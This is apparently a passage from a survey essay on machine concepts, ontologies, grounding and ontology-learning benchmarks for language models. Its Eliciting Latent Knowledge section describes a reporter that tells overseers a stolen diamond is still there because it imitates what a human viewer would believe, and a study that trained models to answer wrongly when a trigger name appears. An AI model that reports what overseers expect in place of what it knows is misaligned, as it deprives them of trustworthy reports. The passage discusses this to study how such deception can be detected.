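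Zhang and colleagues conclude that the categories affect the model's answers but are only partly separate from its other knowledge. Some of this mixing is reasonable. If Amsterdam were a country, it would be odd for it to still be in the Netherlands, and a good ontology might contain an axiom that rules this out. Broad classes such as food, material and geographical feature were harder to change cleanly than narrow ones such as airport and currency, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to find an upper ontology inside a model.

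Another general distinction is between properties that belong to a kind and properties that are merely common in it. Tigers have stripes because they are tigers, whereas most cars just happen to have radios. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) found that earlier language models responded to how common a property was but struggled with the distinction, while GPT-4 succeeded. Text therefore seems to contain enough information to learn the distinction, although some psychologists have argued that people could not learn it from experience.

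### Do different models end up with the same concepts?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. A common test gives two models the same items, for example pictures to one and their captions to the other, and lists each item's nearest neighbours in each model. The more the lists overlap, the more alike the models' representations are. Huh and colleagues found more overlap between more capable models.

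Some of this similarity may be an artefact. A larger model has more layers, so a researcher who reports the best match between any two layers has more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by comparing each score with those from randomly mismatched items. After the correction, measures of overall geometry showed little convergence, but larger models were still more alike in which items they placed close together.

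Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend when it uses the best match over layers, so overall convergence remains an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it reports that untrained networks were even more alike than trained ones. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from their shared design. The paper also reports that trained models were most alike on the hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

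*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical problem for the hypothesis, one that even perfect agreement between models would not solve. Suppose two models always respond alike, and both respond to cows on a dark night as they do to horses. Their agreement does not determine whether they both represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or both represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and make none.

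### Can text alone fix what words refer to?

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. Their argument is close to Harnad's problem of how symbols get their meaning. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. When a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful reply because it has never encountered bears or sticks.

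This was a poor prediction of behaviour, since language models do give sensible advice about bears. But Bender and Koller could still hold that the models' words refer to nothing. The argument about Fido and the Eiffel Tower supports them, because any pattern of relations among words would stay the same if the things they refer to were all swapped around.

The first of two main replies, which Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill made in 2022, is that much of a word's meaning is its role among other concepts, and a model can learn that role from text. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues had already found that the geometry of colour words in BERT partly matches that of human colour perception. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models organise thousands of object concepts in a human-like way. These findings are good evidence that text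 conveys how concepts relate to one another, but those relations alone don't answer the point about Fido.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen do answer it, by looking outside the model. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because of how other people used it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words might refer in the same way, through a chain of use that leads back to people who have seen the trees. But Putnam intended to use the word as others did, and it is unclear whether a language model has such intentions or needs them to refer.

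Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They describe two routes from a question to claims about the world. In the first, a person reads and interprets written content, and can also experience the world directly. In the second, a model turns content into tokens, trains on them and produces more tokens, which a person then interprets. The model's only link to the world is through content that people have already grounded.

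They count the model's answer to a question h as sound if:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The left side is the set of claims a reader takes from the model's output, and the right side is the set an ideal human could draw from reliable content. Any claim in the first set but not the second is a hallucination, even if it is true.

Mandelkern and Linzen could accept nearly all of Floridi and colleagues' account. Both sides trace whatever meaning a model's words have back to people, but they disagree about whether borrowed reference is real reference. The account fits a model that learns only from text better than one that controls a robot or checks its predictions against camera images, because the robot or camera gives the model a link to the world that doesn't pass through anyone's writing.

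### Carrying a goal to a new model of the world

The match between a machine's concepts and ours matters when someone gives the machine a goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by its programmers as the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense, in which case the goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

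The proposed solution is to translate the new model's states into the old model's and then apply the old goal. For each new state, the translation φ gives the probability of each old state, and a second translation goes the other way. A program adjusts both translations until each model can closely reproduce the other's predictions. Predicting an action's result in the new model should give nearly the same answer as translating the state into the old model, predicting the result there and translating back. The two models should also predict the same observations.

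In de Blanc's example, an agent's model has a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The program's best translation was:

| Old place | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
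| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave place 4 a value of 1 and the others 0, so the value of each new place is the number below it in the last row. The agent therefore goes to new place 5, the right-hand end, as most people would want.

A goal in the middle of the corridor translates less clearly. If the agent had wanted old place 2, new place 2 would be worth 1 and new place 3 about 0.5. The translation also makes poor predictions in the middle. An agent that moves right from new place 2 arrives at new place 3, but predicting the move through the old model gives new place 4 a probability of 72 per cent. The ends of the corridor translate well because the agent can see them.

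de Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also always returns some translation, even when nothing in the new model deserves the old name. A goal about witches would still produce a table of numbers.

### The diamond and the photograph

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center examined a similar problem for trained networks in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Nobody writes down a trained network's model of the world, so there are no labelled states to translate. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and uses a predictor to forecast what the camera will show. Its owners train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's activations. They can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer.

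| What happens | What the camera shows | Reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge | Reporter that imitates a human viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | an empty stand | no | no |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | the diamond | no | yes |

If the training includes only the first two cases, both reporters get every answer right, so training doesn't favour the honest one. Adding photographs to the training doesn't solve the problem if there are tricks that no human would detect. A mismatch of ontologies makes the problem worse. If the predictor represents the vault in terms that have no counterpart to *diamond*, translating them may be very complicated, and training may produce a reporter that imitates a human because that is simpler.

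The main objection is that this worst case may never occur. The report sought a method that would work whatever concepts the predictor had, and rejected proposals that failed in any plausible hypothetical case. If networks tend to learn concepts like ours, a simple probe for the diamond might be enough.

Tests since then have given mixed results. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe to find a model's knowledge without labelled answers. The probe had to give opposite verdicts on "yes" and "no" answers to the same question, since exactly one of them should be true. It was slightly more accurate on average than the models' own answers. But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that many other properties meet this requirement. A probe could accept "yes" whenever the question ends with the word "banana" and "no" otherwise, and be perfectly consistent. When they added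 random words to the questions, the method often detected those words instead of whether the answer was true.

Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, then trained probes on labelled questions without it. By their measure, the best method recovered 89 per cent of the accuracy lost when the name appeared. This shows that a probe can sometimes find knowledge that a model's output does not reflect. Such hidden knowledge may not be common in ordinary models, judging by the title of a more recent study, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* (2026). None of these experiments tests the hard case, because their questions use concepts that people and models already share.

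### Concepts that any learner would find

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, proposed in 2021 that the mismatch may be small. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most of a system's details have no effect far away, and the information that does matter there fits into a short summary. For example, predicting how a gas will move a piston requires the gas's temperature and pressure but not the path of each molecule. He suggested that a wide range of minds would learn roughly the same summaries, and that these include most everyday human concepts.

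Wentworth and David Lorell later gave conditions under which two learners' concepts must match. Take two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, such as two long series of tosses of the same bent coin. A summary is natural if:

1. X₁ and X₂ are independent once one knows the summary.
2. One can work out the summary from either part alone.

The coin's bias meets both conditions, the second only approximately. Suppose that a machine uses summary M, a person uses summary H, and both are natural. Condition 2 means that H can be computed from X₁ or from X₂. Condition 1 means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so the two copies of H computed from them are also independent given M. The copies are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it has a single possible value. H therefore has only one possible value once M is known, which means that M determines H. By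 the same argument H determines M, so each can be translated into the other. Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version for conditions that hold only approximately.

The main objection is that the theorem does not identify which concepts meet its conditions. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued in 2023 that the mathematics did not yet support the broader claims about what minds will learn, and that there was little experimental evidence. Whether a summary is useful also depends on what one wants to predict. A concept such as *consent* or *fair price* may matter a great deal to people but be of little use to a system with other tasks.

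The Othello model is a small success for the hypothesis. It learned from random moves, without any human description of the board, and its concepts translate exactly into ours. Language models that organise animals as we do are weaker evidence, since they learned from text written by people who already had those concepts. The disputed results on convergence support, at most, agreement about which things are similar.

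People do not all share one set of concepts either, as the upper ontologies' different models of a table showed. Suppose someone points at a table and tells a machine to make sure this thing continues to exist. A machine using DOLCE's concepts must prevent the table's demolition, but one using BFO's, in which the thing is a portion of wood, could take the table apart and still obey.

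## Language models that build and use ontologies, 2023 to 2026

Writing an ontology by hand is slow, and language models can evidently supply much of the content. Since 2023 researchers have therefore used models to build ontologies. They have also given models ontologies built by people to see whether the models make fewer mistakes.

### Four jobs and one score

The Pizza ontology, a common teaching example, shows what building one involves:

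- Typing a term: Capricciosa is a NamedPizza.
- Finding the taxonomy: NamedPizza is a subclass of Pizza.
- Finding other relations: pizzas have toppings.
- Writing axioms: whatever *hasTopping* points to is a PizzaTopping, and nothing is both a topping and a base.

Most studies report F1, which combines precision P (the share of a model's answers that are right) with recall R (the share of the right answers that it finds):

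F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model can have high recall but low precision, or the reverse. In *When Does Bigger Help?*, Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza (2026) asked models to assign types to 19 terms from an ontology of emotions. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, found every correct type, but only a quarter of its answers were correct, so its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 40 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna gave no wrong answers but assigned a type to only one term, so its F1 was 10 per cent. GPT-5.5 had the highest F1, at 72 per cent.

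### Recognising a hierarchy and writing one

The broadest test is the work of Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *OntoURL*. They turned 40 ontologies into 58,981 questions, and took the wrong options in multiple-choice questions from nearby classes, such as a class's siblings. For some questions they used an inference engine to derive facts that the ontologies do not state. They tested 20 open models, the largest with 72 billion adjustable numbers. These are some of the scores for that model, Qwen2.5-72B:

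| Task | Form of answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a stated class relation | multiple choice | 92.6% correct |
| Recognise one that has to be inferred | multiple choice | 92.1% correct |
| Judge a statement in description logic | true or false | 68.4% correct |
| Match the classes of two ontologies | written | 21.6% F1 |
| Build a class hierarchy | written | 0.1% F1 |

No model scored above 1.6 per cent on building a hierarchy. The gap between these scores and those in the first row is too large to reflect a difference in knowledge alone. Zhang and colleagues report that models often failed to write valid triples without examples to copy, and that a few examples helped modestly. A multiple-choice question also supplies the candidate classes, whereas a model building a hierarchy must pick the right links from a great many possible ones.

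Some of the answers may be wrong too. To illustrate inference, the paper treats testa as a subclass of seed coat, seed coat as a subclass of seed, and seed as a subclass of plant embryo, and concludes that a testa is a plant embryo. But a seed coat is part of a seed, not a kind of seed. Such errors may be rare, since expert reviewers approved more than 95 per cent of the questions they sampled, but where they occur, a model would lose marks for answering correctly.

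### Guessing the designer's axioms

Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology Learning with LLMs*, removed the axioms from nine ontologies and asked twelve models to restore them from the names of the classes and properties. The average scores were low:

| Axiom | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass | every turtle is an animal | 35.9% |
| Subproperty | whoever owns a turtle owns a pet | 10.6% |
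| Disjointness | no turtle is a dog | 9.5% |
| Domain | whatever owns a turtle is a person | 3.8% |
| Range | whatever *ownsTurtle* points to is a turtle | 3.0% |

OpenAI's o1 did best, averaging 19.7 per cent. Neither making a separate request for each type of axiom nor adding examples helped much. The ontology's subject made more difference to the scores. For subclass axioms, the average was 64 per cent on FOAF, a well-known ontology of people and their contacts, and 22 per cent on a music ontology.

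The scoring was strict. If an ontology makes Pizza a subclass of Food and Food a subclass of Thing, a model that answers "Pizza is a subclass of Thing" gets no credit, although this follows from the other two. Domain and range also depend on design decisions that can't be read off the names. The domain of *teaches* could reasonably be Teacher, Person or something wider that includes schools, but only the designer's choice counts as correct. People find domain and range confusing too. Bakker and colleagues' summary of the five axiom types swaps their formulas.

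### The hardest job depends on the test

In *OntoLearner*, Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) collected 180 ontologies and tested twelve open models, with up to 80 billion parameters, on 26 of them. In a small test on 393 items from the Gene Ontology, many models scored 70 to 75 per cent on subclass relations but only 15 to 18 per cent on other relations, which suggests that taxonomy is easier for models than other relations.

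Taxonomy was the hardest part of the full test. A model had to find each class's parents among all the classes in the ontology, and F1 ranged from about 2 to 42 per cent depending on the model and subject. The best score in biology was 11 per cent. Even within the small test, results on one ontology don't generalise well to another. Qwen3-14B scored 78 per cent on the Gene Ontology's subclass relations but 22 per cent on those of a materials ontology.

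Part of the problem arises before the language model sees the question, when a search program turns the class names into vectors and picks the most similar ones as candidates. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot show whether *animal* is the parent of *dog* or the reverse. In the Gene Ontology, true parent-child pairs had similarities from 0.60 to 0.97, while some wrong pairs scored above 0.8. For one of the best search methods, asking a language model to guess plausible parents before the search raised the share of true parents among the candidates from about 34 to 48 per cent.

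The study of model size used the same kind of pipeline, with ten candidates for each question, on four ontologies. It included stronger models:

| Best F1 on any of the ontologies | Qwen3.5 and 3.6 | GPT-5.5 and 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing terms | 58% | 79% |
| Taxonomy | 24% | 42% |
| Other relations | 12% | 20% |

These figures probably understate the models' knowledge. The smallest models accepted nearly every candidate the search returned, yet found only 62 per cent of the correct parents in the emotion ontology and 19 per cent in one on materials data. The search apparently left the other parents out of its ten candidates, so no model could have chosen them. Some of the samples are also tiny. The highest score on other relations comes from an ontology with twelve correct answers.

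Larger models did better on some tasks but not others. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters beat one with 122 billion at assigning types to terms in all three ontologies used to test this, but did worse on taxonomy. GPT-5.5 beat its successors on many of the tests. None of the four benchmarks includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the benchmark scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

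A model with a low F1 can still help an ontologist, who can reject bad suggestions quickly. Babaei Giglou and colleagues cite work in which experts had to make only minor changes to a model's proposals for extending an existing ontology.

### Filing terms under the top level

An upper ontology is of little use until someone classifies a subject's terms under its categories. Alcides Lopes and colleagues in Brazil have tried to automate this using short definitions of the terms. For example, gold "is a soft yellow malleable ductile … metallic element", and evening "is the latter part of the day". A language model turns each definition into a vector. A program then finds the most similar definitions among those people have already classified, and copies their categories. Gold's vector is close to those of iron and silver, which DOLCE classifies as amounts of matter, and evening's is close to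 those of day and night, which it classifies as temporal regions.

Lopes, Carbonera and colleagues (2023), in *Using terms and informal definitions to classify domain entities*, trained a neural network containing a language model to classify terms directly. It reached an F1 of 94 per cent over 82 categories from two versions of DOLCE. This is a "micro" average, which counts every term equally, so common categories weigh more in it than in a "macro" average, which counts every category equally.

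*How to classify domain entities into top-level ontology concepts*, by Lopes, Carbonera and colleagues, describes the later comparison of definitions, which used WordNet definitions as the classified examples and Wikipedia definitions as the test. The best model had a macro F1 of 86.6 per cent. This shows that the method can handle new wording, but not necessarily new things, because many things, such as gold, appear in both sources.

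Terms from subjects a model wasn't trained on are harder to classify. In *Cross-Domain Classification of Domain Entities into Top-Level Ontology Concepts Using BERT*, Lopes, Carbonera and colleagues used a model to sort terms from 81 biomedical and related ontologies into four of BFO's categories. They trained the model on eleven subjects and tested it on the twelfth. The average macro F1 was 62 per cent, even though the model had far fewer categories to choose from than in 2023.

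Some of the high scores within that average mean little. In anatomy the model scored 99 per cent on independent continuants, BFO's category for things, such as organs, that don't depend on something else to exist. But 37,017 of the 37,641 anatomical terms belong to that category, so a program that always chose it would also score 99 per cent. In the ontologies about information, where only 32 terms belong to the category, the model scored 14 per cent on it.

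*Unveiling influential factors in classifying domain entities into top-level ontology concepts*, by Lopes, Carbonera and colleagues, used BERT, a 2018 model that ran on the team's one graphics card. Results varied with how specialised a subject was and how its ontologists wrote their definitions. A newer model would probably do better, but it would still depend on the definitions. As a remedy, the team suggests including some terms from the new subject that people have already classified. This assumes that people agree on the classifications, but experts disagree about which BFO category phenotypes (an organism's observable traits) belong to, so the team left them out of the cross-subject test.

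### Giving a model facts to work with

A language model cannot have learned from its training what a company sold last week, but it can look this up. Suppose someone asks who made the painting that Bob is interested in. With a knowledge graph, the steps are roughly these:

1. The model finds the identifier for the right Bob.
2. It writes a query with two patterns, *Bob interestedIn ?x* and *?x creator ?y*.
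3. The database matches ?x to the Mona Lisa and ?y to Leonardo da Vinci.
4. The model receives these triples with the question and writes the answer.

Each step can go wrong. The model may pick the wrong Bob, or use *owner* instead of *creator*. The graph may lack the fact, or the model may ignore what it retrieved. Errors in the first two steps are the most troublesome because the database still returns a true fact, but not the one the user asked for.

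In 2023 Juan Sequeda, Dean Allemang and Bryon Jacob compared two ways of using GPT-4 to answer questions about an insurance database. GPT-4 answered 16 per cent of the questions correctly when it wrote queries for the database directly, and 54 per cent when it queried a knowledge graph of the same data, with an ontology. The three researchers worked for data.world, a company whose product is built on knowledge graphs. People had also put meaning into the ontology that the database's table and column names did not convey, so the comparison did not test the format alone. Current models are much better at writing database queries, so the gap may now be smaller.

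Allemang and Sequeda then used the ontology to check the queries. Suppose the ontology states that *soldBy* links a policy to an agent, but the model writes a query in which an agent is sold by a policy. A program detects the conflict with the domain of *soldBy* and sends the model an explanation, which the model uses to rewrite the query. With this check, 72 per cent of the answers were right, 8 per cent were "I don't know" and 20 per cent were wrong. The check relies on domain and range axioms, the two types that models were worst at restoring in Bakker and colleagues' test. For now, that is a good reason for people to write these axioms, or at least review them.

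The same kind of check works on an agent, a model that takes actions as well as answering questions. A schema catches entries of the wrong kind much more easily than false ones. If an agent tries to enter Hill School as the teacher of class 2C, a schema that requires a teacher to be a person can block the entry before it reaches the school's records. It won't block an entry for Mr Potter, who has resigned, unless it also requires a current contract and the records are up to date.

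### From English to a proof

A language model can also leave the reasoning to a theorem prover. In LINC, which Theo Olausson and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model translates each sentence into first-order logic, and the prover determines whether the conclusion follows. LINC repeats the translation several times and takes the most common result.

On ProofWriter, a set of puzzles in simple, regular English, GPT-4 scored 26 percentage points higher with the prover than when it reasoned step by step in words. On FOLIO, whose sentences are more natural, the two methods did about equally well. The prover was the same in both cases, so the difference probably lies in the translation. Consider this example:

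- Every pupil in class 2C has a teacher: ∀x (Pupil(x) ∧ In(x, class2C) → ∃y Teaches(y, x))
- Ann is in class 2C: In(Ann, class2C)

A reader can tell that Ann has a teacher, but the prover cannot derive this because nobody wrote Pupil(Ann). Lenat's group spent years filling in this "white space" of unstated knowledge. If a translation uses *Teaches* in one sentence and *TaughtBy* in another, the prover will treat them as unrelated. A shared ontology can standardize the names and link the two relations, but it cannot detect a well-formed translation that differs in meaning from the original sentence.

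Lenat and Marcus had proposed joining Cyc to language models in this way. Alexis Tudor and colleagues answered their paper in 2025 with a much smaller reasoner, s(CASP), which they argue can meet all sixteen of its requirements for trustworthy AI and two more, detecting inconsistency and assuming alternative worlds. Its rules look like this:

flies(X) ← bird(X), not abnormal(X)

abnormal(X) ← penguin(X)

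The reasoner is goal-directed: it starts from the question and works backward. To answer whether Tweety flies, it first tries to prove that Tweety is a bird, and then that Tweety is abnormal. If it can't prove that Tweety is abnormal, it concludes that Tweety flies, and can print the steps. If someone adds that Tweety is a penguin, it can prove the abnormality and no longer concludes that Tweety flies. Starting from the question also helps the reasoner avoid rules unrelated to birds, which is part of what Bar-Hillel had asked of McCarthy in 1958.

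Cyc acquired most of its specialised reasoners because general methods were too slow on millions of assertions, so a small set of mechanisms that covers the whole list, though attractive, may also be too slow at that scale. Tudor and colleagues' applications, which include a chatbot, show that their approach can work in limited settings, but not how well it would work at Cyc's scale. The approach also still needs a person or a model to supply the rules.

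### Mathematics, where it works

Mathlib is a large formal knowledge base, built by mathematicians, that language models use very well. It is a shared library for Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called Lean's kernel checks that every step of a proof follows. Volunteers have been writing Mathlib since 2017, and by 2025 it held more than 200,000 theorems. As with Cyc, people largely built it by typing in what experts already knew.

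In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. As Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. The proof took up 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), along with a later version of only 76,000 lines. Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, but a program could check them. People still have to make sure that Lean has checked the right statement,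 which is short. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is:

∀s (ζ(s) = 0 ∧ s ≠ 1 ∧ ¬∃n (s = −2(n + 1)) → Re(s) = 1/2)

Here s is a complex number, n is 0, 1, 2 and so on, ζ is Riemann's zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of s. The formula means that every zero of the function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part one half. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition includes one at 1.

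Explicit representation works in mathematics partly because mathematicians agree on their definitions. They may argue about the most convenient way to define a prime number in Lean, but they can prove that the alternatives are equivalent. No such proof would show that a table in DOLCE is the same thing as a table in BFO. Theorems about primes also have no unstated exceptions, whereas the rule about peanut butter fails if the crumb is small enough.

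Checking proofs matters as much, and Lean's kernel only has to check them, not find them. This makes Lean useful for machine reasoning even though its language is so expressive that no program can decide every question in it, which by Brachman and Levesque's argument should make it a poor choice. A language model can propose any number of faulty steps without harming the result, because the kernel rejects them. A program can check a common-sense argument in the same way, but a proof checker takes premises as given, and if the conclusion is that a patient had no reason to lie, the doubtful part is usually a premise.
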